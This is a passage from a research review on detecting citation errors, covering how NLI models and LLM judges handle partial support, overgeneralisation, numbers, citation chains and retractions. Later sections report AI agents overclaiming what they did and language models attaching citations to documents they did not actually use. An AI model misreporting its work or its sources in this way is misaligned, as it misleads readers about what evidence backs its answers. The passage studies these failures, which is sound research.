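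The share of errors in a dataset also affects F1. Because 65% of the citations in this dataset are wrong, a checker that flags every citation would have an F1 of 0.79 for the errors. At the audits' error rate, the same checker would have an F1 of 0.29.

A model that checks simple claims well may do worse on real citations. Huang and colleagues trained T5, a small language model, on SciFact's single claims and on the citations from the Smith and Cumberledge audit. Its F1 for contradictions was 0.73 on SciFact and 0.04 on the audited citations. The way the researchers merged the audit's labels exaggerates this difference.

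Nguyen and Bagci (2026) offer a more direct comparison in *ScientistCrew*, where they tested similar checks on planted and natural errors. Their system uses AI agents to write research papers. One agent compares each citing sentence with the cited paper's abstract, and another compares each claim about the study with a list of what its data support. They redirected five citations to the wrong paper and exaggerated six claims, for example by extending a result on one dataset to two. Over three runs, the agents caught every planted error and raised only two false alarms.

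Two readers then audited five finished papers written by AI and found five sentences that claimed more than the study had tested. The claim-checking agent caught three of them, but it also flagged 24 of the 173 sentences the readers had accepted. Five sentences is a very small sample, and they concern a study's own results rather than a cited source. Still, the readers found only one wrong number among the 618 they checked, so a test made of altered numbers would have revealed little about the errors that remained.

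### Partial support hidden by a strong match

Partial support is easy to miss because most of the claim matches the source. Liu and colleagues reproduce a real example from the Sarol corpus, in which the citing authors linked a high body-mass index to heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer, but cited a pooled analysis of 97 cohorts that covers heart disease and stroke and does not examine cancer. A detector that scores the whole sentence may give it a high score because of the parts that match. Taking the highest score over several passages does not expose the missing part.

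The evidence for this weakness comes mostly from tests of shared wording, such as those by Godbole and Jia. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-7B also tended to rely on overlapping words before they trained it for the task. Before that training, the model labelled 87% of the SciFact claims as supported. It accepted a claim that 90% of deaths from sudden infant death syndrome occur in babies under six months old, although the abstract was about the syndrome but contained neither figure. It also accepted a claim about autophagy, a process by which cells break down their own parts, that its abstract directly contradicted.

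Training corrected these mistakes on SciFact, which suggests that a detector can learn not to rely on shared words. But the trained model's F1 for wrong citations in the audit was only 0.19 with abstracts. Neither study scores NLI models separately on partially supported citations, so it remains an inference that these models often miss the unsupported part of a claim when the rest closely matches the source.

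Some LLM judges accept partial support because they are prompted to. The prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a paper on reasoning over conflicting documents, includes an instruction to be generous and count partial support as support. A judge following that instruction would pass the citation about cancer.

A stricter judge can make the opposite mistake. One correct citation in Liu and colleagues' dataset mentions a collection of "user questions". The cited passage describes training data for a program that classifies what users want, but never mentions questions. The annotators accepted the claim because such a program has to work on what users ask. GPT-6.1-sol called it partial evidence. Of the eight models, three chose "correct" and five chose an error. Human checkers also disagree about partial support, so a detector's verdict on such a claim depends heavily on the rule it has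 learned or been given.

### Wider populations and settings

An author can repeat a finding correctly but apply it to more people, places or methods than the source covers. Often the author only omits a restriction such as "in men", so nearly every remaining word appears in the source.

LLM judges seem to need reasoning to identify these errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an F1 of 0.03 for overgeneralisation when it answered directly and 0.39 when it reasoned first. The scores don't distinguish missed cases that the model passed as correct from those it flagged under another label.

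Nguyen and Bagci traced one missed case to its cause. An AI-written paper contained the sentence "Wrong training labels can cost a linear classifier accuracy", but the study had tested only one linear classifier, logistic regression. The checking agent linked the sentence to a supported claim about logistic regression and accepted the broader wording. When the same agent read the paper without the list of supported claims, it flagged the sentence. A citation detector could fail in the same way if it finds a closely related passage and treats it as proof of the whole claim, though Nguyen and Bagci didn't test that in this experiment.

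Nguyen and Bagci then had the agent list what the study had not tested before checking each sentence. The agent caught four of the five overreaching sentences instead of three, and its false alarms fell from 24 to 21. A simple program that searched for the listed terms caught two, with 12 false alarms. The researchers wrote the new rules after seeing the errors, so the rules may work less well on other papers.

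A judge's instructions can also permit this kind of error. The prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* allows a specific instance to support a general claim, so a finding about Twitter would support a claim about all social media. *RankJudge* (2026), which describes a way to generate tests for LLM judges, uses a more cautious prompt that allows reasonable inferences but not unsupported extrapolation. The judge still has to distinguish between the two.

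Language models may also read research findings more broadly than scientists do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each written as a general statement in the present tense ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense version or a hedged version. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

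| Group | Rating of general statements, compared with laypeople |
|---|---:|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 |

The past tense ties a finding to the people studied. Compared with laypeople, psychologists lowered their ratings more when they saw it, and the two models lowered theirs less. A judge that responds as weakly to the past tense as these models did might accept a trial in one group as support for a claim about everyone. The same tendency could also make a judge stricter, because a judge that reads "statins reduce the risk" as a claim about all people has more reason to reject it when the source covers only some. Peters and colleagues did not ask the models to compare a claim with a source, so we can't tell from their study which effect is stronger.

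Authors also often overgeneralize their own findings. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts on AI model evaluation present a result about particular models as if it applied to AI in general. A later author who copies the claim from such an abstract will match its wording, even if the experiments support much less. The risk that NLI models will miss this is mostly inferred from their tendency to accept claims that share words with the source.

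### Causes, hedges and exaggeration

Replacing an association with a cause changes only a few words. In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) measured how closely 13 million citing sentences follow the papers they cite. They used a model that other researchers had trained to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely the scientific information in two sentences matches. They compared each citing sentence with the results and conclusions in the cited paper and kept the highest score.

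One source reported that exposure to music and the mother's voice during pregnancy "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours. The citing authors wrote that such exposure "might prevent" autistic traits. The pair scored 4.147, well above the 3.5 or so that most pairs score, and Chen and colleagues present it as an example of high fidelity. An auditor might call it a minor error, because "might prevent" is still a causal claim, even though it is hedged.

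One example can't show how often this happens, and the model measures similarity, not entailment. NLI models and LLM judges may be weak on causal wording, but this is an inference. The taxonomy of Liu and colleagues has no separate type for changes in causal wording. Annotators could class such a change as an entity error, which covers altered verbs, or as an overgeneralisation, so the published scores don't show how well the models detect it.

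Detectors can also lose a hedge, such as "may" or "in one small study", before they judge a claim. Splitting the claim into parts can remove the hedge, and the grounding prompt in *RankJudge* includes an instruction to ignore hedges. That instruction is about conversational filler in a chatbot's answers, but a judge that applied it to scientific claims would treat "may reduce" and "reduces" as the same.

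There is less reason to think that language models miss hedges entirely. In the study by Peters and colleagues, hedging changed the two models' ratings of how widely a finding applied about as much as it changed laypeople's ratings. ChatGPT-5 differed more from people in the wording it preferred. To report a significant result, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose an unhedged general statement, which ChatGPT-5 chose 52% of the time. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants. This preference could lead ChatGPT-5 to exaggerate in its own writing, but it is weak evidence about how the model would check someone else's.

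Judges also disagree about what counts as exaggeration. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges assessed 1,602 runs in which AI agents carried out scientific requests, and noted whether the agent had claimed more than it had done. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of the runs, at least two in 26.9%, and all three in 12.9%. A detector could therefore look much stricter or more lenient depending on which judge it is scored against.

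A graded score may suit exaggeration better than a yes-or-no verdict. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a system that compares claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper, and rates how far the claims go beyond it. The annotators who rated claims could consult the paper's peer reviews. In the experiments, a model learned to give such ratings but still reasoned poorly about evidence in figures. The same idea could work for citations, but the source passage would have to include the study's design and limitations as well as its main result.

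### Descriptions cited as recommendations

Carlsen and Glenton (2011) reviewed how researchers choose and report the number of focus groups in a study. In the 220 papers they examined, the number of groups ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5, and most researchers gave no reason for their choice. Carlsen and Glenton noted that clear guidance on sample size was lacking, and did not offer any.

Other researchers then cited the review as if it had recommended a sample size. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one team wrote that it had conducted three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". Glenton and Carlsen followed up these citations in *When “Normal” Becomes Normative* (2019) and found that in 50.7% of the citing articles, researchers had used the review's figures to justify their own sample size.

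Some of these errors are visible in the wording. The review recommends no number, so a detector should reject the sentence about three focus groups. But it might miss the error because the sentence and the source cover the same topic and method, and both discuss sample size.

Misuse of a source is harder to detect when the stated fact is correct. Suppose an author writes, "We held five focus groups, which is typical of published studies," and cites a source that found a median of five. The source supports the statement, but the author mistakenly implies that common practice is enough to justify the number. A detector that checks only stated facts would pass the sentence, and would be correct by that standard.

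Wakeling and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Stang and colleagues traced citations of a commentary that opposed using the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, a tool for rating study quality, in systematic reviews. In 98% of what they called indirect quotations, authors cited the commentary as support for using the scale. If an author writes only "We rated the studies on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale" and cites the commentary, the author implies that the commentary endorses the scale but makes no claim about the commentary that a detector could compare with its text.

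There is very little evidence on how detectors handle this kind of error. Liu and colleagues class the focus-group citation as over-specific, a type on which LLM judges scored 0.17 to 0.52. But that type covers any general finding that an author presents too narrowly, so the scores are little evidence of how judges handle recommendations. For NLI models, we again infer the risk from how they handle topical overlap.

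### Wrong numbers

LLM judges are comparatively good at spotting wrong numbers, with F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.87 when they reason first. Some of their remaining mistakes come from accepting loose approximations rather than from poor arithmetic. In the test by Liu and colleagues, one source reports 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an older one, and the citing sentence puts the difference at 300. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference as 278 but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation.

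Many readers would also accept the claim with the altered figure. Liu and colleagues count it as an error because an annotator changed the figure on purpose, and their prompt has no rule about rounding. An auditor would reject the claim under a stated tolerance of 5% but accept it under one of 10%.

A number in a claim can also match the source but mean something different. Huang and colleagues examined mistakes by language models they had trained to return three NLI-style labels. One source reported that Nigerian physicians showed the largest *increase* among doctors trained in sub-Saharan Africa who were working in the United States. The model labelled as supported a claim that they were the largest *group*, although a group can have the largest increase without being the largest. The models also made mistakes when units changed, as with a vitamin D level given in nanomoles per litre.

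Sometimes checking a claim requires a number that neither the claim nor the source contains. One claim put the number of symptomless carriers of vCJD, the human form of mad cow disease, in the United Kingdom at 1,000. The source gave only an infection rate. The annotators used the population size to work out that the claim was wrong, but the model classified the information as insufficient. An editor would still receive a warning, but with the wrong reason for it.

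These examples show that each kind of mistake occurs, but not how often. We infer that NLI models that return only a score have trouble with altered numbers, because they tend to accept sentences that share words with the source, and changing a digit leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

### Names and terms that models correct

LLM judges scored only 0.39 to 0.55 on entity errors (wrong names and terms), even though these look easy to detect. One reason, Liu and colleagues found from the judges' written reasoning, is that the judges tended to correct the mistake before comparing the sentence with the source.

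In one case, the citing sentence contained "device learning" where the source had "machine learning". Qwen-3.6-Plus called the phrase "a minor typo" and marked the citation correct. That is defensible as a judgment about support, since a reader can guess what the author meant. But such phrases can be a sign that someone has replaced words to disguise copied text, and an editor would want to know. The team found a real paper that has "device getting to know algorithms" for "machine learning algorithms".

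The same habit does more harm when both terms are real. One published sentence calls diabetic macular oedema a leading cause of blindness among people of working age. The cited passage says this about diabetic retinopathy, a related but different eye condition. If a model treats the wrong term as a slip for the one in the source, it will pass a claim about the wrong disease.

The written reasoning is good evidence that models sometimes make such corrections, but the low scores may also have another cause. The entity type covers nouns, verbs and adverbs as well as names, so it overlaps with several other types, and a model may notice the changed word but choose a different label. NLI models produce no written reasoning, so to look for the same behaviour in them, researchers would have to swap names in otherwise identical sentences and measure how far the entailment score falls.

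### The 1980 letter as a test case

A detector can read Porter and Jick's letter in full. Leung and colleagues (2017) found 608 articles that cite it. In 439 of them (72.2%), the authors cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 491 (80.8%), they did not mention that the patients were in hospital, so they did both in at least 322 articles. *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis* (Becker and Fiellin, 2017) reports that the journal later added a note that authors had cited the letter "heavily and uncritically".

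The first two claims in the table below are shortened from the ones CBS News quoted. The third comes from *The opioid epidemic*, a review of opioids and the blood-brain barrier. The review repeats the letter's numbers correctly but places the four cases of addiction after the patients left hospital. The other two are simplified versions of common claims. The last column gives predictions based on how detectors handle similar sentences, not test results.

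| Citing claim | What a careful reader would find | Why a detector might pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain patients with no history of abuse are at no risk. | The letter reports four cases. | The letter's conclusion also links having no history of addiction to a low risk. |
| Addiction rarely develops in painful conditions. | The letter covers only hospital patients. | "Rarely" matches "rare", and only the population differs. |
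| Of 11,882 patients given a narcotic, four had well-documented addiction after leaving hospital. | The letter contains nothing about the period after discharge. | Both numbers match. |
| Fewer than 1% of patients treated with opioids become addicted. | The letter covers only hospital patients and gives no such rate. | Four divided by 11,882 is 0.03%. |
| Addiction is rare in patients treated with narcotics. | The patients studied were all in hospital. | The letter's title makes the same statement. |

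The claim of no risk should be the easiest to catch, because it conflicts with a number in the text. The claim about discharge is more deceptive, because the added detail makes the letter seem relevant to people who take opioids at home. Jick said in 2003 that the study had not followed patients after they left hospital. To catch this error, a detector would have to notice that one phrase is unsupported in a sentence whose numbers are all correct.

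The percentage in the fourth claim is also flawed because the letter counts cases only among patients with no history of addiction, and doesn't say how many of the 11,882 patients had such a history. Dividing the cases by 11,882 therefore doesn't give the rate for patients without a history of addiction or for all patients. A judge that allows simple arithmetic, as most standards of support do, could easily miss this.

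The last claim is the hardest to reject. The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", does not mention hospitals. A detector that takes the highest score over all the text could pass the claim on the title alone, whatever the five sentences below it contain. A detector could therefore approve the claim in many of the 439 articles that cited the letter as evidence that addiction is rare.

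An editor could expose the missing restriction by rewriting the claim to name the people it is about. In an article that recommends long-term opioids for back pain, the claim would become "Addiction is rare in outpatients who take opioids for chronic pain". Nothing in the letter supports the words "outpatients" or "chronic", so the detector would have a specific mismatch to find, as it did when Nguyen and Bagci listed what a study had not tested.

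## Errors that comparing claim and passage cannot show

Even a detector that judged every pair of claim and passage correctly would pass some misleading citations. The passage may only repeat somebody else's finding, or a later page may contradict the claim. The journal may have retracted the paper, or the citing author may have left out every study that disagrees. A checker needs information from outside the pair to find these faults.

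### Indirect citations and the chains they form

A detector passes an indirect citation, which cites a secondary source instead of the original, because the passage does state the claim. But the secondary source may misreport the original. For example, a review may say that a drug halves the risk of stroke when the trial it cites found something else. Even when the figure is correct, the citation credits the wrong study. One author in the survey by Wakeling and colleagues complained about such a case because "it is not my study that supported the statistic". Indirect citations made up 4% to 9% of the total in four audits that Wakeling and colleagues review. A single one does little harm if the original finding is sound.

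Many distorted citations together can make a belief seem better supported than it is. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the belief, and the 675 citations that connected their statements about it.

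Most of the support reached later papers through reviews. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations from paper to paper, and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. The reviews contained no new data on the question. Greenberg uses the term "amplification" for this growth of a belief through papers that present no data on it.

Path counts exaggerate the growth. If a review cites four data papers and ten later papers cite only the review, there are 14 citations but 54 paths, because each later paper adds a path to the review and one to each data paper the review cites. Between 1996 and 2007, the supportive paths in Greenberg's network increased 777-fold, to 220,553, but the supportive citations increased only sevenfold, to 636. Citation counts better measure how often authors repeated the belief.

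A detector would pass much of this amplification, because the reviews did state the belief. It might catch some of the other distortions. Twenty-seven papers stated, as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, that β amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear. Nine of their 37 supporting citations led to papers with nothing about the order of events, and a detector should flag those. Another paper proposed only that the deposits "may represent early changes", but a later paper cited it for the fact that they come first. A detector that checks for hedges could flag that citation, but it would pass later citations of the second paper, which states the claim as fact.

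Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of loss on a larger scale. From their 13 million pairs of sentences, they drew about 50,000 matched pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same original. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the original. In the papers that also cited an intermediary, sentences about the original scored 0.06 lower for fidelity on a scale from 1 to 5. Their fidelity was also lower when the intermediary had described the original less faithfully.

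A difference of 0.06 is small, but this design may miss the worst cases. All of these authors cited the original, so the comparison leaves out true indirect citations, where an author cites only the intermediary. It also covers only one intermediate step, while Greenberg's chains could have many. On the other hand, citing an intermediary doesn't prove that an author relied on it, and the authors who cited one may have differed in other ways.

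To catch an indirect citation, a checker could look for a reference marker in the evidence passage, follow it and judge the claim again against the next source. But a marker doesn't always mean that the finding came from another paper, since authors also write sentences such as "We found a 50% reduction, in line with earlier trials [12]". *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes an open-source program that does part of this. It downloads the cited papers it can find and compares each claim with them. It then checks the entries in those papers' reference lists, but only to see whether they exist and have correct details. It could therefore establish that the trial behind the review is real, but not that the trial supports the figure.

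Following a chain of citations can also fail to reach a primary source. In *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”*, a reviewer quotes the study's finding that "no single primary source of the claim could be identified" for a widely repeated statement about suicide among doctors. Every chain ended in a paper that gave no further citation, contained no apparent claim or was inaccessible. *Micropublications* proposes giving claims machine-readable links to the data and methods behind them. A program could then follow a chain without interpreting prose, but someone would first have to create the links correctly.

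### Several references for one sentence

Authors often put several references at the end of a compound sentence. Wakeling and colleagues surveyed cited authors, and some couldn't tell which part of such a sentence their own article was meant to support. A detector has the same problem, and its result depends on whether it checks the sources one at a time or together.

The table shows which parts of this invented sentence each source supports: "The drug lowers blood pressure, prevents strokes and rarely causes side effects [2–5]."

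| Source | Lowers blood pressure | Prevents strokes | Rarely causes side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

Four reasonable rules give four different results:

| Rule | Citations that fail |
|---|---|
| Each source must support the whole sentence. | All four |
| Each source must support some part of it. | 5 |
| The sources together must support the sentence. | None |
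| The sentence must lose support if the source is removed. | 2 and 5 |

The first rule penalises an author for combining evidence, which is normal in a literature review. Judging the sources together solves that problem but misses an irrelevant source cited alongside good ones. Removing one source at a time exposes the irrelevant source. However, it also flags source 2, which is sound but duplicates part of source 3. Researchers often cite two trials for one finding because the second makes it more credible.

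The most informative check is to fill in the first table, with a verdict for each part of the sentence against each source. Some claims still require judging the sources together. If one source gives the effect of drug A and another gives the effect of drug B, neither alone supports the statement that A works better, but the two together might.

Research on citation errors offers little guidance on which rule works best in practice. Chen and colleagues left out sentences with several sources, and Sarol and colleagues compared each citation with one source at a time. Their annotators often used the unclear-target label for grouped references. Before training, the researchers replaced each citation marker with a placeholder, using different ones for single and grouped references. The model could therefore have learned that grouped references are often labelled as errors, without comparing anything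 with the source. This may be how it distinguished unclear citations from irrelevant ones when neither had an evidence passage.

Some automated systems already judge sources together. For example, the fact-checking system by Hasan and colleagues removes redundant citations. An editor who removed such citations from a literature review would delete useful corroboration.

### Sources whose authors reject the claim

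A source can contain a sentence that supports a claim even though its authors argue against that claim. They may be summarising a view before criticising it, or describing a method that they later reject. *Case study in major quotation errors* (Stang, Jonas and Poole, 2018) documents an extreme example, the misquotation of Stang's 2010 commentary on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale. Stang had concluded that the scale's quality score had "unknown validity at best" and was unacceptable for ranking studies in meta-analyses.

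By December 2016 the commentary had 1,250 citations. In a random sample of 100, 94 of 96 systematic reviews misrepresented it, a misquotation rate of 98%. Stang and colleagues conclude that most of the citing authors had not read it. The scale's developers had described the scale only on a website, so authors who wanted a published reference may have chosen the commentary because it was easy to find. The commentary had no abstract, so readers of its PubMed entry saw only the title.

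Whether a detector would catch the error depends on how the citing author words the sentence. "The Newcastle-Ottawa scale is a validated instrument" conflicts with the commentary's ending, and a detector that retrieved the ending should flag it. But if the sentence only describes what the scale measures, a matching description in the commentary would be enough for it to pass. A detector limited to titles and abstracts would have had almost no text to check against, because the commentary has no abstract. Stang and colleagues suggest that commentaries should have abstracts, which would help both people and detectors.

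After judging the passage, a checker would also need to test whether the citing author's use of a method or claim fits what the source's authors conclude about it overall. This would be possible if the checker always received the source's conclusion along with the best-matching passage. Samsonau's program sorts citations by purpose into eight classes, including evidence, contrast and tool. It would probably class a citation of the commentary as "tool", which has a weight of 0.4 in its experimental integrity score, compared with 1.0 for evidence. However, none of the six steps in its main pipeline compares the citing author's purpose with the source's conclusion.

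### Tables, figures and supplementary files

Some evidence isn't in a paper's running text. Suppose the text of a trial report describes a fall in blood pressure in the treated group, but the size of the fall, 4 mmHg, appears only in a table. A citing author who reports the figure is correct, but a detector that reads only the text will find no support for it. Conversely, if the text contains a rounded or mistaken number and the table contains the right one, the detector will pass a claim that repeats the number in the text.

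The Sarol corpus leaves out such citations, so a detector will probably perform worse on articles full of specific numbers than it does on the corpus.

A checker has to extract the tables, describe or read the figures, and download supplementary files, which journals often publish separately. Samsonau's program uses a vision-language model, an AI system that accepts both images and text, to describe figures in the manuscript and the cited papers. It uses the descriptions of the cited papers' figures to look for contradictions with those papers' text. But the step that verifies citations searches the cited paper's sections for passages related to the claim, so it may not count figures as evidence. A judge that receives the whole PDF could read the tables and figures itself, but this needs testing, since the model in *RIGOURATE* reasoned poorly about evidence in figures.

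Until such tests exist, a detector can at least give a different verdict, such as "evidence may be in Table 3", when the passage refers to a table or figure that the detector hasn't processed. An editor would then know where to look, whereas "unsupported" could lead them to think the author made a mistake.

### Retracted and outdated sources

A retraction doesn't change what a paper's text entails. If the data were fabricated, a claim that reports them accurately will still match the paper, and a detector will pass it.

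Citing a retracted paper is easier to catch than the other faults because Retraction Watch maintains a database of about 60,000 retractions. Samsonau's program compares the identifiers of cited papers with a local copy of the database and gives a retracted source a reliability score of 0. If the journal has published an expression of concern, a warning that falls short of retraction, the program multiplies the score by 0.3. According to Samsonau's comparison of tools, publishers' screening systems also look for retractions.

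The program handles retracted papers in a source's own reference list more crudely. Each one lowers the source's score by 0.15, up to 0.30. A review that rests on five retracted trials therefore loses no more than one that mentions two in passing. To tell the two reviews apart, someone would have to check which of their conclusions depend on the retracted work. An editor also has to read the citing sentence, because an author may cite a retracted paper to discuss the retraction.

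Outdated sources are harder to find. A statement about "current guidelines" can match the 2010 edition word for word after a newer edition has reversed the advice. No comparable list records which findings later research has overturned, and none of the reliability signals in Samsonau's scoring scheme covers this problem. A checker would have to search for later editions and reviews on the same question, then judge whether they change the answer. Checking a source's age is a poor substitute for that search because many old findings still stand.

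### Contrary evidence left uncited

An author can cite every source accurately and still mislead readers by choosing only sources that agree. Greenberg compared the citations received by ten papers with original data on β amyloid in muscle. Four papers, all from one laboratory, supported the belief he was studying, and six contained data that weakened or refuted it.

| | Supportive papers | Critical papers |
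|---|---:|---:|
| Number of papers | 4 | 6 |
| Share of the 214 citations | 94% | 6% |
| Average citations per paper | About 50 | About 2 |

The neglected data included examinations of 35 patients by three independent laboratories. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two of the other critical papers came from the laboratory that had published the four supportive ones. Its researchers never cited one of them again, though they cited other original data about β amyloid 104 times.

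Greenberg then simulated a network without this bias by adding citations to critical papers that were already available wherever an author had cited equivalent supportive work. In the real network, a standard method for ranking websites by their links had identified ten authoritative papers, all favourable to the belief. In the simulation, five of the six critical papers also became authorities. This suggests that selective citation was enough to explain their obscurity, though it doesn't show whether the belief is true. The study also covers only one belief, and Greenberg classified the statements while a second investigator checked 17% of the papers.

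*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern for operations to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations among 51 follow-up studies and the other bowel cancer studies they cited.

The omission can be accidental. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher recalls citing three twin studies on children's language disorders in talks for a year or two while forgetting a fourth with very different results. The researcher had even collaborated with the fourth study's authors. A detector would have correctly passed all three citations.

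Checking for selective citation has to start with the literature instead of the reference list. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* sets out such a method for trials of fat-controlled diets in heart disease. The researchers collected trials and reviews, classified them and recorded which papers each review cited. They stored the result as a matrix:

G_ij = 1 if there is a citation between papers *i* and *j*, and 0 otherwise

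With such a matrix, a checker can compare the shares of supportive and contrary evidence that an author cited. If a review cites four of the five available supportive trials and one of the five contrary trials, it covers 80% of one side and 20% of the other. The reviewers may have had good reasons, such as serious flaws in the trials they left out, so the gap is a reason to ask about the selection but doesn't prove bias.

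Samsonau's program starts from the manuscript's own references, as citation detectors generally do, so it never checks studies that the author omitted. A language model with a search tool could list the omitted studies, but its search would also need testing for bias in which studies it leaves out.

### Citations the model did not use

A language model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such a citation correct but not faithful. It defines a citation as faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. If a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, its answer and citation may look the same whether or not it used the document.

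Some systems deliberately add citations after generating an answer. In one method that *MedCite* (2025) describes, a language model answers a medical question without citations, and a search system then finds papers for each statement. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design.

It is debatable how much it matters to a reader if a system writes a claim first and then finds a passage to cite. A passage that supports a claim is evidence for it whichever came first, and people also look for references after writing a sentence. The greater danger is that a system searching for support will ignore documents that contradict the claim. Readers may also assume that the answer came from the documents and trust it more than they should.

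Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They took short phrases that the model had attached a citation to, such as "Emperor penguin", appended them to other documents and asked the questions again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. The abstract reports that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured how often the model cited documents with planted phrases, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A claim that repeated the abstract's figure as a general rate would still pass a check against the abstract.

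Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal signals from one run to the other, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that the decision to cite is partly separate from the process that produces the answer, but the detailed analysis covered only simple factual questions in one sentence pattern.

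In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory. They changed a number, often a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They classified an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the new number and from memory if it gave the original. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four models that cited regularly, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

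The rate depends on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may reject an implausible date but accept one that was changed less, so the test partly measures how readily the model accepts what the passage says. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the rate for current frontier models is unknown.

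NLI models could not tell answers from memory apart from answers that used the passages. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. With Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory matched the number in the cited text, yet the NLI model gave them a higher average entailment score than the answers that used the passages (0.33 against 0.21). The test is therefore better evidence that NLI models fail to detect altered numbers.

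A more successful method compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. It ranked an answer from memory above one from the passages about 79% of the time, but it mostly detected whether the model had memorized the fact, and a model can still take a memorized fact from the passage. Flagging answers is worthwhile only if precision exceeds 1 / (1 + c), where *c* is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, but the detector's precision peaked at 0.45. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25, and flagging reduced the total harm from errors for three of the six models.

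Changing the passages and asking the question again is a more direct check. A system's operator can do this for answers that contain a suitable number, but a reader who has only the finished text and its citations cannot.

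## Setting up a check and reporting its results

Suppose an editor runs a detector over 10,000 citations, of which 17% are wrong, about the rate in the medical audits. The detector has a recall of 0.51, like the better of the two Gemini 1.5 Pro methods on the Sarol corpus, and an assumed specificity of 0.80.

| | Citation is wrong | Citation is correct | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector flags it | 867 | 1,660 | 2,527 |
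| Detector passes it | 833 | 6,640 | 7,473 |
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 25.3% of the citations, and about 34% of the citations it flags are wrong. The flags are useful even though most are false alarms, because a flagged citation is twice as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. However, 11% of the citations it doesn't flag are also wrong.

In practice the editor knows only the right-hand column. People have to supply the rest by reading and labeling a sample of the citations, and their labels are only as reliable as the definitions they use.

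### Defining the claim and the labels

Setting up a check starts with deciding what counts as one claim. For citations, a workable unit is one marker, one source and the words that the marker covers. If the unit is the whole sentence, the detector will report an error when a source doesn't support statements that belong to another reference or to the citing author. Automatic splitting also needs checking, because the detector would judge the wrong words wherever the split is wrong. The tool that Mocan and colleagues built assigns each marker its own part of the sentence, and the assigned part was correct for 86% of the citations in eight manuscripts.

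The editor should also decide in advance whether to count citations that only give credit or background, and how to treat statements with several references. If the editor decides after seeing the results, the error rate can depend on which awkward cases someone chose to drop. The detector must first have the right paper, and only 93% of the PDFs that the same tool downloaded matched the cited work.

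Some sentences in AI-written text have no citation, so the score depends on whether you divide by the number of citations or the number of sentences. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer in which one sentence has a citation that fully supports it, one has a citation that partly supports it, and one has no citation. If partial support earns half a point, the answer scores 0.75 per citation but 0.50 per sentence. One system at TREC 2024 had an equally large gap, scoring 0.70 per citation and 0.45 per sentence.

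Human checkers and the detector should both use at least three levels of support: full, partial and none. Partial support can later be merged with another level, but recovering it from yes-or-no labels requires rereading the sources. The choice can change the result a lot. The 17% in the example includes minor errors, and judging by the audits, counting only major ones would lower it to about 8%. Contradictions need a separate label because they call for a different remedy. "Could not check" also needs its own label, or claims that cite paywalled articles will be counted as unsupported.

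### Labelling a sample by hand

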